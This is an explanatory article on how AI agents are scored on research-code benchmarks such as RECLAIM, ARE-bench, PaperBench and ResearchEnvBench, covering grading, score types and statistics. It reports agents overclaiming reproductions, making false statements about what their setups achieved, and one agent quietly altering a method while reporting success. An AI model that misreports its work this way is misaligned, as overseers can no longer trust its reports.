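# How reliable are AI agents on research-code tasks? Variation across stages and runs, small task counts, and how results should be reported

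## What are research-code tasks, and how are agents scored on them?

Research code is the software behind a scientific paper. Its scripts clean the data, train a model or run a simulation, and compute the numbers in the tables. Getting this code to run on another machine, or rewriting it from the paper's description, is difficult even for people. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) cites one long replication effort in machine learning that reproduced 162 of 255 papers without using the original code. AI agents now do a growing share of this work. *RECLAIM* notes that Anthropic and OpenAI both report that their researchers increasingly let agents run experiments, while the researchers still judge which results to trust.

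A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring them, and its result is usually a single percentage. To interpret that percentage, a reader needs to know what the tasks required, who or what judged the attempts, how many tasks there were, and how many times the agent tried each one.

### One task, from instruction to score

RECLAIM consists of 100 machine-learning papers from the NeurIPS 2025 conference. For each paper Salunkhe and colleagues fixed in advance one published number to reproduce, how close the agent must come to it, and an allowance of computing time. One of the papers introduces TAMI, a method for predicting which links will appear next in a network that changes over time. Its authors released their code but no trained model. The task is therefore to train the model and reach an average precision of 98.89% on a dataset drawn from Wikipedia, averaged over five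 trainings. (Average precision measures how well a model ranks true links above false ones.)

The language model in this example was Muse Spark 1.2, from Meta. A language model alone only produces text, so it needs a scaffold, often called a harness. This is a program that turns the model's text into actions, feeds back the results, controls how much of the history the model receives, and decides when to stop. The RECLAIM scaffold offers seven tools, including a command line, a file editor and a command that runs a program on a graphics processor (GPU). It trims old results when the model's memory fills up, and it ends the attempt when the model stops calling tools, uses up its computing time or reaches 300 rounds. The model and scaffold together make up the agent. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, Anthropic's guide for developers, notes that an evaluation of "an agent" measures the two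 working together.

The agent received the source text of the TAMI paper, links to the released code, and the target number, but not the settings that produce it. It started in a nearly bare software environment and installed the machine-learning libraries itself. The paper sets a parameter called gamma to 0.9, but the agent found that the training script never passed this value to the part of the model that uses it, so that part defaulted to 0.5 without warning. The agent added the missing argument, checked that the edit had taken effect, and ran a short trial. It then launched five full training runs, each with a different random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in a run. The program crashed because it called a function by a name that did not exist, so the agent corrected the name and finished the job. The five results ranged from 98.88 to 98.92, with a mean of 98.90, and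 the agent submitted them with a report that listed every change. The attempt took 82 rounds and used 2.4 of the 8 available GPU-hours.

In benchmark terms, the paper and its target make up one task, and a complete attempt is one run (a "trial" in Anthropic's guide). The grader decides whether a run succeeded. Here the grader was another language model, Claude Sonnet 5, which scored the run from 0 to 10 using a rubric, a written list of criteria. It was instructed to treat the agent's report as unverified claims and to trace each number to the command that produced it. It gave the TAMI run a 10, and any score of 8 or more counts as a reproduction.

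An agent's own verdict is a poor substitute for a grader's. Across 100 papers, four agents claimed a total of 128 reproductions, but the grader credited them with 73. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the strongest of the four, claimed 19 and was credited with 27, while MiniMax-M2.7 claimed 43 and was credited with 10.

Graders can also be people or ordinary programs, such as a test that passes or fails. According to Anthropic, tests are cheap to run and give the same answer every time, but they can reject a valid solution that their author did not foresee. It adds that language models can grade open-ended work, though their verdicts can vary and need checking against human ones, and that people set the standard but are slow. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) found that an expert could take tens of hours to grade one attempt at replicating a paper. Because human grading takes so long, many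 research-code benchmarks rely on language models instead. In RECLAIM, three people scored the same runs without seeing the model's grades, and their verdicts on what counts as reproduced agreed with the model's with an F1 of 0.82, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

### Four kinds of task

Research-code tasks differ mainly in how much of the work already exists when the agent starts, and in who chooses the method.

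In some tasks, the agent must rerun released code. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, 2026) gives agents a study's data and scripts, a list of which scripts to run and which to skip, and no internet access. *DeployBench* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) covers only the first stage of this work. The agent gets a paper, its code repository and a minimal Linux machine, and a hidden test checks whether a designated experiment from the paper runs.

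In other tasks, the agent must reimplement a paper's code from the paper's description. PaperBench, the best-known example, uses 20 papers, and agents may not look at the authors' own code.

In a third group of tasks, agents try to improve a given metric using any method they choose. In MLE-bench, agents build models for past competitions on the data-science site Kaggle, and each entry is ranked against the historical leaderboard. Salunkhe and colleagues point out that a good result there does not show whether an agent can carry out a prescribed method in an unfamiliar environment and reach the number its authors reported.

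The remaining kind of task is a single request within an ongoing project, such as repairing a training script after a failed run. *ARE-bench* (Lin, Ren and colleagues, 2026) contains 75 such requests from researchers' real working sessions. It leaves the old drafts and failed attempts in place, so success also depends on respecting earlier decisions.

Scores depend heavily on the kind of task. In RECLAIM, the best agent reproduced 41% of papers where the authors had released code, data and trained models, 27% where it had to train the model itself, and 15% where it had to write the code. Salunkhe and colleagues tested four agents, none of them from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, which they left out because of cost. Scores also depend on which papers are selected. Recent models score close to the maximum on CORE-Bench, an older test of rerunning code that includes only papers whose results were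 known to be reproducible. RECLAIM's 41% comes from papers whose authors had released everything, but nobody had first confirmed that the code reproduced the results.

### Strict success, partial scores and pass@1

Most research tasks have several requirements, and there are two common ways to add them up. Suppose a benchmark has $N$ tasks, task $c$ has $n_c$ requirements, and $r_{c,k}$ is 1 if the agent's run meets requirement $k$ of that task and 0 if it does not. Lin and colleagues define the two scores as follows:

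$$\text{strict success rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{c=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[\,r_{c,k}=1 \text{ for every } k\,\right]$$

$$\text{partial score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{c=1}^{N}\frac{1}{n_c}\sum_{k=1}^{n_c} r_{c,k}$$

The strict success rate is the share of runs that meet every requirement. The partial score gives credit for incomplete work. If an agent attempts two tasks with ten requirements each, and meets ten in one and nine in the other, its strict success rate is 50% and its partial score is 95%.

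Gaps of that size occur in practice. GPT-6.1-Sol, the strongest model on ARE-bench, has a partial score of 92.7% and a strict success rate of 66.2%. *PAPERBENCHX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 93 reproduction tasks from 12 research areas. The best agent had a partial score of 59.08% but fully reproduced only 13 tasks (13.98%). The choice of score can also reverse a ranking. On ARE-bench, Qwen3.8-Max is ahead of GLM-5.3-Flash on strict success (37.8% against 30.7%) but behind it on partial score (85.5% against 86.7%).

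Benchmarks also calculate partial scores differently. ARE-bench gives equal weight to every requirement within a task. PaperBench arranges its requirements in a tree and weights each branch by importance, so a submission's score partly reflects what the rubric's writers thought mattered most. A 60% on one benchmark is therefore not equivalent to a 60% on another. Strict rates are easier to interpret, but they also depend on how many requirements a benchmark has and how demanding they are.

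Both scores describe runs, and an agent that repeats a task may do better or worse the next time. The usual headline figure is therefore pass@1, the probability that a single run at a task succeeds, averaged over the tasks. Evaluators estimate it by running each task several times, calculating the success rate on each task and averaging those rates. GPT-6.1-Sol, for example, attempted each of the 75 ARE-bench tasks three times, and 149 of its 225 runs met every requirement, which gives its score of 66.2%. RECLAIM's rates also estimate pass@1, but from one run per task. For k runs at the same task, pass@k is the probability that at least one succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all of them do.

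### Standard deviation, standard error and confidence interval

A benchmark score is an estimate from a limited number of tasks and runs, and three basic statistics describe how precise it is. In *On Using Standard Deviation or Standard Error of the Mean*, Habibzadeh (2025) explains them using the example of 36 randomly chosen people whose blood sugar has a mean of 106 mg/dL and a standard deviation of 30 mg/dL.

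The standard deviation measures how widely values scatter around their mean. If the values follow a bell curve, about 95% of them lie within two standard deviations of the mean, here between 46 and 166.

The standard error describes the scatter of the mean itself. Another 36 people would have given a slightly different mean, and the standard error is the typical distance between such a mean and the true mean of the whole population. One divides the standard deviation by the square root of the number of measurements:

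$$\text{standard error} = \frac{30}{\sqrt{36}} = 5$$

A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors to either side of the mean, in this case from 96 to 116. The 95% describes the method rather than any single interval. If many teams repeated the study and each computed its own interval, about 95 in 100 of those intervals would contain the true mean.

In a benchmark, the sample is made up of tasks instead of people. If 36 randomly chosen tasks gave an average partial score of 60% with a standard deviation of 30 points, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 50% to 70%. Halving its width would take four times as many tasks, because the width is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tasks.

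Papers often print a score followed by "±" and a second number, but what the second number measures varies. Lin and colleagues report 66.22 ± 5.39 for GPT-6.1-Sol, where 5.39 is the standard deviation of three overall scores, one from each pass through the same 75 tasks. It measures how much the overall score varied between passes. It is not a confidence interval, and it doesn't indicate how the agent would have done on 75 other tasks.

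### Three questions behind the word "reliability"

People use "reliable" for at least three properties of an agent's work. The discussion below covers all three separately, because evidence for one is not evidence for another.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) treat consistency, or whether an agent succeeds each time it tries, as one part of reliability. They argue that an average success rate hides it. For example, of two agents that each score 50%, one might solve the same half of the tasks on every attempt, while the other has an even chance on every task. A researcher can learn which work to give the first agent, but has to check everything the second one produces. RECLAIM ran each agent once per paper, so the TAMI run can't show whether Muse Spark 1.2 is consistent, and a second attempt might have missed the bug.

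Whether a second team can obtain the same benchmark score depends on how much the first team recorded. *Reining in an Agentic Harness for High Energy Physics* (2026) argues that without its full configuration and the record of its runs, a score can only be quoted. Small choices in the set-up can matter a great deal. Alizadeh and colleagues wrote a prompt for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and Claude Code fixed software incompatibilities without being explicitly told to. When they gave the same prompt to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, it did not do this consistently, and its accuracy averaged 47.2% over three runs. They therefore report a second version of the prompt. A team that knew only the names of the agents would not know which prompt produced a published score.

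A passing grade does not always show whether the scientific result holds up when someone reruns the agent's code. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) observes that an agent that wrote plausible code and an agent that actually reproduced a number can leave the same final repository, so a reader needs a record of the execution to tell them apart. Of the systems in the survey, 83% release their code, but only 38% release random seeds and execution traces.

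Scores can also reflect luck, especially when an agent tries many variants and reports the best. *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) describes an agent for aerospace control problems. The system reruns the leading candidates on fresh seeds before it accepts a best result. A candidate passes only if its average beats the baseline by at least two of the baseline's standard deviations and it meets the safety constraints on every seed. PaperBench copies the agent's code to a fresh machine and runs it from scratch before grading. RECLAIM's grader can recompute a score from saved outputs but never repeats the experiment, so the TAMI run's score of 10 is based on the logs and files of the original attempt.

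## At which stages of research work do agents fail?

Research work involves designing an experiment, setting up the software, writing and running the code, analysing the output and writing up the result. An agent may be good at one of these stages and poor at another, and its overall score does not show which. Several benchmarks therefore score stages separately. Their results differ on which stage is hardest, partly because they divide the work differently and partly because some stages have longer checklists than others.

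### Writing code and running it

PaperBench, released in April 2025, was an early attempt to separate writing code from running it. Starace and colleagues developed its rubrics with the papers' own authors and divided the 20 replications into 8,316 pass-or-fail requirements. A submission passes a code-development requirement if, judging by the source code alone, it appears to implement a given step of the paper correctly. It passes an execution requirement if a given experiment ran when the evaluators launched the submission from scratch. It passes a result-match requirement if the output of that run agrees with a particular finding, for example that removing one component of a forecasting method lowers its accuracy in every set-up.

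Starace and colleagues included the two types of requirement besides result match so that agents could earn credit for partial progress. Result-match requirements alone would be enough to test whether an agent had replicated a paper.

Running and grading full replications is expensive, so they also released a cheaper version called PaperBench Code-Dev, which keeps only the code-development requirements and never runs the code. OpenAI's o1 model scored 43.4% on it. On the full benchmark the best agent, built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0%. Those figures come from different models, but Starace and colleagues also compared o1's scores on the two versions and fitted a line through them:

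$$\text{full score} \approx 0.45 \times \text{code-only score} + 0.05$$

At a code-only score of 43.4%, the line gives a full score of about 25%. The correlation between the two scores was 0.48, so the code-only score explained about a quarter of the variation in the full score ($0.48^2 \approx 0.23$). Agents that wrote plausible code for a paper often made little progress beyond that.

One reason may be that the agents' scripts ran for only 5.5 minutes on average, although the limit was 12 hours and an expert would need at least several days to replicate each paper. Machine-learning PhDs did better but also fell far short of full replication. On three of the papers, their best of three attempts scored 41.4% after 48 hours of work, while o1 scored 26.6%.

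Those models date from early 2025, and scores on the code-only version have since come close to the maximum. The Qwen team reports 93.0% for Qwen3.8-Max, a result cited by Lin and colleagues, who point out that even a score that high doesn't show whether the code runs or reproduces the paper's results.

### Seven stages on ARE-bench

The most detailed stage results for current models come from ARE-bench, which Lin and colleagues published in November 2026. The researchers who made the benchmark's requests supplied their complete project folders and the recorded sessions. For each request, Lin and colleagues restored the folder to its state just before the original agent responded. A folder holds 41 files on average, and in 65% of the tasks an agent had produced some of those files earlier in the session.

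The agent under test receives the request, the folder, a description of the available tools, and a summary of earlier decisions that still apply. It does not see the checklist, which averages 15.6 items per task (1,173 in total). A language model, GLM-5.3, marks each item as passed or failed and must cite evidence. The items describe outcomes, not methods, so an unexpected but valid solution can pass. Some items cover things the researcher never stated, but only where a competent researcher could have inferred them at that point. During construction, each task's author checked every item that an agent failed in a trial run and revised the task if the failure was not genuine.

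Seven models each attempted the 75 tasks three times. GPT-6.1-Sol ran in Codex and the other six ran in Claude Code, so its lead may partly be due to the scaffold.

| Model | Strict success rate (%) | Partial score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 66.2 | 92.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 56.9 | 90.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 39.6 | 89.3 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 37.8 | 85.5 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 30.7 | 86.7 |
| Kimi-K3 | 28.0 | 85.3 |
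| Qwen3.8-27B | 25.8 | 79.7 |

Agents usually delivered what the researcher wanted but often got the content wrong. Depending on the model, 72% to 88% of runs passed every item about completeness, but only 31% to 71% passed every item about correctness. In one task, an agent revising a review article on cuproptosis, a form of cell death, cited research on a different form, ferroptosis, as if it described the same mechanism.

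To break the results down by stage, Lin and colleagues gave every checklist item a stage label. A run passes a stage if it passes all of the task's items with that label. Most tasks involve several stages, about three on average, so the same task can count towards the pass rates for design, code and writing.

| Stage | Tasks | Items per task | Mean strict rate of seven models (%) | Weakest to strongest model (%) |
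|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data and environment | 20 | 2.3 | 86.4 | 80.0–95.0 |
| Survey of literature and problem | 26 | 4.3 | 77.7 | 65.4–88.5 |
| Code | 32 | 6.8 | 71.3 | 59.4–85.4 |
| Analysis | 34 | 2.7 | 71.2 | 58.8–86.3 |
| Writing | 31 | 8.6 | 61.9 | 47.3–80.7 |
| Design | 41 | 6.5 | 59.5 | 40.7–76.4 |
| Execution | 33 | 5.2 | 57.4 | 39.4–76.8 |

Design and execution are among the three lowest-scoring stages for every model, and the models differ most on these two stages. The strongest model leads the weakest by 37 points on execution but by only 15 on data and environment.

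Models rank quite differently from stage to stage. Kimi-K3 is third on code, ahead of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8-Max, but last on writing and second-last on execution. Qwen3.8-Max is fourth overall but second on writing, and Claude Opus 5.5 beats GPT-6.1-Sol on design. A model chosen for its coding results alone could therefore perform poorly at other stages of a project.

The absolute rates probably understate how well agents do on everyday requests, because Lin and colleagues kept only tasks of medium or high difficulty and usually looked for requests near the middle of a session. In a side experiment on ten sessions, the model GLM-5.3 had a partial score of 91.6% on requests near the midpoint, compared with 95.9% just before and 97.7% just after. Each figure comes from only ten tasks, so the dip is uncertain.

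### Does the ranking survive an adjustment for checklist length?

The stage rates are not directly comparable, because passing every item becomes harder as the number of items grows. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of passing each item, independently of the others. It would pass a two-item stage 81% of the time and an eight-item stage only 43% of the time. Writing has nearly four times as many items per task as data and environment, so its longer checklists could account for some of the 24-point gap between them.

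A rough correction runs this calculation backwards. If a stage has $n$ items per task and a strict rate of $S$, the chance of passing a single item is

$$p = S^{1/n}$$

This gives $0.574^{1/5.24} \approx 0.90$ for execution and $0.712^{1/2.71} \approx 0.88$ for analysis. The values for the other stages are 0.92 for design, 0.94 for survey and for data and environment, and 0.95 for writing and for code.

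The order of the stages changes considerably. Data and environment loses its clear lead, writing moves from fifth to near the top, and analysis drops from fourth to last. Analysis has almost the same strict rate as code, but agents had to satisfy two and a half times as many items on code.

This calculation is only an illustration, because it assumes that items fail independently, which is clearly wrong. GPT-6.1-Sol passed 92.7% of items on average. With 15.6 items per task and independent failures, it would have met every requirement in about 31% of runs, but it did so in 66.2%. Its failures must therefore cluster, with several in some runs and none in many others. This clustering makes the formula overestimate the chance of passing an item, and the error tends to be larger for stages with many items.

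At the opposite extreme, all the items in a stage would pass or fail together, so the number of items would make no difference and the original ranking would stand. The truth lies somewhere between the two cases. Execution is one of the two weakest stages in both, so its low rank does not depend on the assumption. But analysis ranks last if items fail independently and fourth if they fail together.

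Checklist items also vary in difficulty. A checklist's writer can divide the same work into two broad items or six narrow ones, and a broad item is easier to fail. Each stage's rate comes from only 20 to 41 tasks, so chance could account for some of the smaller gaps between stages.

### Setting up the software from nothing

ARE-bench's high rate for data and environment does not show that agents can set up a machine for research code, because the projects were already under way and Lin and colleagues supplied the software packages that were present when the researcher made the request. In addition, 67 of the 75 tasks needed no GPU.

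*ResearchEnvBench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested the harder case on 44 machine-learning repositories, all created since January 2024. Most need GPUs, and many can spread a training job over several. For each repository, the agent started on a Linux system with two GPUs and their drivers but no machine-learning libraries. It could install anything and add files, but it could not edit the repository's code. Hidden checks then tested whether the software worked.

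The four agents passed the simplest GPU check for 79.5% to 93.2% of the repositories. This check tests only whether the installed machine-learning library can detect the GPU. The repository's own training or inference program ran on one GPU in only 41.9% to 48.8% of cases, and on several GPUs in 34.4% to 37.5%. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5, for example, got the GPU detected in 41 of 44 repositories but got the program running on it in only 18 of 43. The totals differ slightly because not every check applies to every repository, but the difference is far too small to explain the drop.

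Most failures came from components that a generic installation leaves out. Many repositories rely on extensions written in a lower-level language, which must be compiled for the exact library versions on the machine. *Sapiens*, a project from Facebook's research group, depends on the mmcv package, which can appear to be installed when its compiled part is missing. Two agents reached the point where the GPU was visible, then failed because that part was missing. Each had worked for more than ten minutes and filled more than 11 gigabytes of disk. Other programs stopped because the agent had not installed a logging tool or a second machine-learning framework they needed.

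The NexAU agent used about 20 times as many tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) as Codex, but each got 11 of 32 repositories running on several GPUs. Because the two agents differ in model as well as scaffold, the comparison can't show how a larger token budget would affect either one.

In reports on their own work, the agents also often claimed capabilities that the hidden checks showed they had not achieved. Wang and colleagues counted 20 false statements for Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5, 18 for Claude Code with GLM-4.7, 16 for NexAU and 4 for Codex. Codex's count was low partly because it often left fields blank when it was uncertain. Its success rates on one GPU and on several were close to those of the other agents, so the low count does not reflect a better environment.

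These agents used models from around the end of 2025, and newer models may well do better. The gap between the checks matters more than the exact rates. Most of these agents would have scored above 90% on a benchmark that counted environment setup as complete once the GPU was visible, but all would have scored below 50% if the benchmark had required the program to run.

### OpenAI's figures from its own research

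Benchmarks use tasks that someone selected and prepared, but OpenAI has published estimates for the work its own researchers hand to agents, most recently in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026). According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents succeeded without human intervention in an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems. The estimate was 25% for writing inference and serving code, which runs a finished model and delivers its answers to users. Both estimates cover 1 August to 18 October.

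OpenAI also grouped tasks by how long they would take a person. From March to October, the share that agents completed without intervention rose from 23% to 46% for two-to-four-hour tasks and from 13% to 35% for four-to-eight-hour tasks.

Some news coverage left out the condition about human help. In the summary of *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, a TechRadar article by Udinmwen (2026), agents "fail 75% of complex inference coding tasks". But that 75% can also include tasks that an agent completed after a researcher stepped in. Such cases are common. In September, OpenAI found that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks of the previous six months had involved at least one intervention.

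That finding comes from an earlier report in the same series, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), which also explains how the company estimated success. OpenAI used another AI agent, which it calls an agentic classifier, to judge the outcome of each task. It counted only tasks whose outcome it could determine and excluded cases where the classifier was uncertain. If hard or open-ended tasks are more likely to end unclearly, these exclusions would inflate the success rate. OpenAI changed its method for the November comparison, so the September description may not fully apply to the newer figures.

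The percentages also don't come from a fixed set of tasks. Researchers choose what to delegate, and they presumably delegate more of what they expect to work. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI cautioned that its researchers may have changed what they assigned between March and October, so the rise from 23% to 46% may partly reflect different tasks rather than better agents. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the agents' output up to August, so the figures provide little evidence about the design stage.

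OpenAI's figures look almost reversed compared with ARE-bench's. OpenAI's agents did well at monitoring training runs, which is part of execution, the stage with ARE-bench's lowest strict rate. They did worse on inference code, which belongs to the code stage, and that stage is near the top of ARE-bench after adjusting for checklist length. Scoring may explain some of the conflict, because a classifier's overall verdict is a different measure from a checklist on which every item must pass. The work also differs. An agent monitoring a run has to notice that something has gone wrong, while an agent in ARE-bench's execution stage has to decide what to do next, using the scripts, logs and saved models it finds in the project. The label "coding" or "execution" is therefore not enough to predict whether an agent will complete a task.

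### Possible explanations

Lin and colleagues suggest that agents do better where their work produces clear feedback. A failed installation prints an error, and a program either starts or crashes. An experiment that cannot answer its research question produces no error message, so an agent has to rely more on its own judgement in design and execution. In one ARE-bench task, for example, GLM-5.3-Flash planned a comparison of methods and recorded how much computing each used, but it gave no workable rule for matching those amounts. A researcher who followed the plan could not have told whether a better result came from the method or from extra computing.

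Feedback helps only if the agent looks for it. In ResearchEnvBench, agents could have launched the repository's program before reporting that it worked, but Wang and colleagues found that they often inferred success from a clean installation log instead. A single launch may also not reveal every problem. Code that serves a model gives an error when it crashes, but it can also start normally and still be slow or give wrong answers, which may partly explain OpenAI's 25%.

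Task length is another possible cause of failure. OpenAI's agents succeeded less often on four-to-eight-hour tasks than on two-to-four-hour ones, and a longer task gives them more chances to make a mistake and not correct it. But longer tasks are usually harder in other ways too, and OpenAI's comparison does not separate the effect of length from the effect of those other difficulties. ARE-bench provides some evidence that length is not the main cause of low execution scores. Each of its tasks is a single step in a project, and since only 8 of the 75 tasks used GPUs, at least 25 of the 33 execution tasks did not involve a long GPU training job.

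The explanation with the most direct evidence concerns requirements that the current request does not repeat, such as earlier decisions and methods described in the project's papers and files. Lin and colleagues measured the effect of these inherited requirements by scoring the same finished work twice, first on only the items about the requested deliverables and general professional standards, and then with the items from the project's history and materials added.

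| Model | Deliverables and general standards only (%) | With inherited requirements (%) | Full checklist (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 69.3 | 40.0 | 39.6 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 69.3 | 31.6 | 30.7 |
| Kimi-K3 | 69.8 | 28.4 | 28.0 |

In 66 of 225 runs, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash passed everything in the narrower check but then failed at least one inherited requirement. Kimi-K3 did this in 93 runs, more than half of its failed runs.

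Part of this fall is arithmetic, since adding requirements can never raise a strict rate. That alone does not explain why the three models separate, because all of them faced the same additional items. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Kimi-K3 were less than half a point apart on the narrower check and 11.6 points apart on the full checklist. Lin and colleagues selected these three models because they scored alike on the narrower check, so the contrast may be less sharp for other models.

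One task shows how such a failure can escape notice. An agent had to repair the training of CylindFormer, a model that aligns photographs with three-dimensional scans, and the project folder contained the paper that defines the method. In two runs, the agent got training going again, with the model's parameters updating, and delivered saved models and a report. One run passed all 20 checklist items. The other passed 16 because the agent had changed how the program measures distances, weights errors and decides which parts of a photograph and a scan overlap. A researcher who checked only that training had resumed would have accepted both runs and collected results from a method that no longer matched the paper.

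Lin and colleagues do not break the inherited requirements down by stage, so it is unclear how much these requirements account for the low scores on design and execution. Researchers could test this directly by giving agents the same tasks with every inherited requirement written into the request and comparing how much scores improve at each stage.

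## Why do partial successes so seldom add up to a finished result?

Reproducing a published result requires every stage of the work to succeed in the same run, so an agent can do well at each stage on average and still rarely finish. How often it finishes depends on the number of stages and on whether failures at different stages occur in the same runs.

### The product rule

Suppose a project has five stages, and let $S_1$ to $S_5$ stand for success at each. The probability of finishing is

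$$P(\text{finish}) = P(S_1)\,P(S_2\mid S_1)\,P(S_3\mid S_1,S_2)\,P(S_4\mid S_1,S_2,S_3)\,P(S_5\mid S_1,S_2,S_3,S_4)$$

The bar means "given that", so the second factor is the success rate of stage two among runs that passed stage one. The agent finishes 59% of the time if all five factors are 0.9 ($0.9^5$), and 33% of the time if they are all 0.8.

The rule always holds, but benchmarks rarely report the rates it requires. They usually report the share of all runs that passed a stage, including runs that failed at other stages. Multiplying those shares gives the right answer if the stages succeed independently, but can be far off otherwise.

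If an agent passes each of two stages on 50% of tasks, the product of the two rates is 25%. But the share of tasks it finishes could be anywhere from 0%, if it passes the stages on opposite halves of the tasks, to 50%, if it passes both on the same half. With five stages, the finishing rate could be anywhere from 50% to 90% if the agent passes each stage 90% of the time, and from 0% to 80% if it passes each 80% of the time.

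Differences in difficulty between tasks are enough to make success at one stage correlate with success at the others. Suppose that an agent passes all five stages every time on the easy half of a benchmark, but has an 80% chance at each stage on the hard half. Its average stage rate is 90%, so it would finish 59% of tasks if the stages were independent across the whole benchmark. It actually finishes all of the easy tasks and 33% of the hard ones, or 66% overall.

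A derivation in *Beyond pass@1* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion, that the finishing rate falls below the product of the steps' success rates when failures tend to occur together. The derivation is wrong even for two steps. If each step fails 10% of the time and the two always fail together, both succeed 90% of the time. If the steps were independent, both would succeed 81% of the time. The derivation allows at most about 75% when failures occur together.

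### Do failures occur independently?

On ARE-bench, GPT-6.1-Sol's strict success rate was more than twice the 31% expected if failures were independent ($0.927^{15.6}$). Each of the other six models also finished at least twice as many tasks as expected under independence.

Lin and colleagues report that 47 of GPT-6.1-Sol's 76 failed runs missed only one or two items. The other 29 (38%) missed three or more. If items failed independently, only about one failed run in seven would miss that many. Missed items are therefore concentrated in fewer runs than independence would predict, and those runs are worse than the average score suggests.

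SocSci-Repro-Bench, from *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, provides a second check. It has 221 questions about 54 papers from political science, sociology, psychology and communication, with two to seven questions per paper. A typical question asks for one coefficient from a table, and the agent has to run the study's code to find it. A paper counts as reproduced only if the agent answers all of its questions correctly.

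| Agent and benchmark | Parts that must all succeed (average) | Success per part (%) | Predicted if independent (%) | Observed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol, ARE-bench | 15.6 items | 92.7 | 31 | 66.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, ARE-bench | 15.6 items | 79.7 | 3 | 25.8 |
| Claude Code, SocSci-Repro-Bench | 4.1 questions | 93.4 | 76 | 78.0 |
| Codex, SocSci-Repro-Bench | 4.1 questions | 62.1 | 14 | 35.8 |

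These predictions are rough because they assume every task has the average number of parts. Variation in that number alone would raise the finishing rate somewhat.

Claude Code came close to the prediction, while Codex finished more than twice as many papers as predicted. One reason is that Codex gave no answer to 17.8% of the questions, often because it could not install a missing package or correct a file path that worked only on the original author's computer. Such a problem tends to fail every question about a paper at once. Claude Code got every study's code to run, so its errors were more scattered. Even with these breakdowns set aside, Codex finished more papers than predicted. It answered 75.5% of the remaining questions correctly, which predicts about 32% of papers, but it finished 49.2%.

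Outside research code, *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on chains of up to 20 dependent requests to online services. The pass rate on 20-part chains was 33 percentage points higher than the product of the pass rates for the individual parts. Some of this gap comes from the scoring, because the grader checks the final answer and final state but skips earlier steps that no later step depends on. On chains that at least one model passed, 77% of failed runs reached the correct final state and went wrong only in delivering the answer.

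The survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026) calls the independence of errors a useful starting assumption rather than an established law. It concludes that long runs tend to end either well or very badly. Differences in task difficulty would produce that pattern, as would early mistakes that spoil everything after them.

Some evidence supports the second mechanism. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, used a language model to trace the origin of the error in 95 failed runs, mostly on general assistant questions. The typical error occurred 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run ended, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. Because the sample contains only failures, it cannot show how often agents make an early mistake and recover.

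### PaperBenchX: modelling, execution and validation

Clustering raises the finishing rate above the simple product, but the rate can still be very low. The clearest example is PaperBenchX. Wu and colleagues had ten agents attempt the same 93 tasks in electromagnetics, photonics, chemistry, materials science, biology and robotics. For each task, the agent receives a published paper, a description of the experiment to reproduce, and the scientific software used in that field. It must build the experiment and submit a package that runs without help. The evaluators rerun the package from scratch and score only the results it regenerates.

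A task has a median of 38 scoring criteria, and each criterion belongs to one of three stages. Modelling covers the scientific set-up, such as the shape of an antenna or the assumptions behind a chemical simulation. Execution covers whether the software ran properly and, where necessary, converged on a stable solution. Validation covers the analysis of the output and whether the numbers support the paper's claim. The task score is a weighted average of the criteria:

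$$R = \sum_i w_i s_i, \qquad \sum_i w_i = 1$$

Here $s_i$ is the score on criterion $i$, between 0 and 1, and $w_i$ is its weight. Wu and colleagues count a task as fully reproduced if $R$ is above 0.9.

| Model | Partial score (%) | Fully reproduced (%) | Modelling (%) | Execution (%) | Validation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra | 59.1 | 14.0 | 72.7 | 69.4 | 52.8 |
| Fable 5.1 | 58.2 | 12.9 | 71.0 | 69.9 | 51.1 |
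| Fable 5 | 58.0 | 11.8 | 72.1 | 69.0 | 50.4 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 55.1 | 9.7 | 69.9 | 71.2 | 45.3 |
| Opus 5 | 52.5 | 7.5 | 67.0 | 67.2 | 47.8 |
| Kimi-K3 | 49.2 | 7.5 | 62.4 | 60.7 | 42.3 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 46.8 | 5.4 | 64.4 | 61.0 | 41.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 45.5 | 7.5 | 59.9 | 57.5 | 41.1 |
| GLM-5.3 | 40.8 | 7.5 | 51.1 | 51.9 | 37.1 |
| HY3 | 27.5 | 2.2 | 36.8 | 40.6 | 19.7 |

The two GPT models ran in Codex and the others in Claude Code. The results for the two Fable models include tasks that Opus 5 took over after a refusal. GPT-5.6-sol graded every agent, including itself, although automatic checks covered criteria such as units and numerical tolerances.

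Every model scores lowest on validation, though not necessarily because agents are poor at analysing results, since a mistake in modelling also produces wrong numbers at the end. The stage scores are averages of partial credit, not pass rates, so multiplying them does not predict how often an agent will finish.

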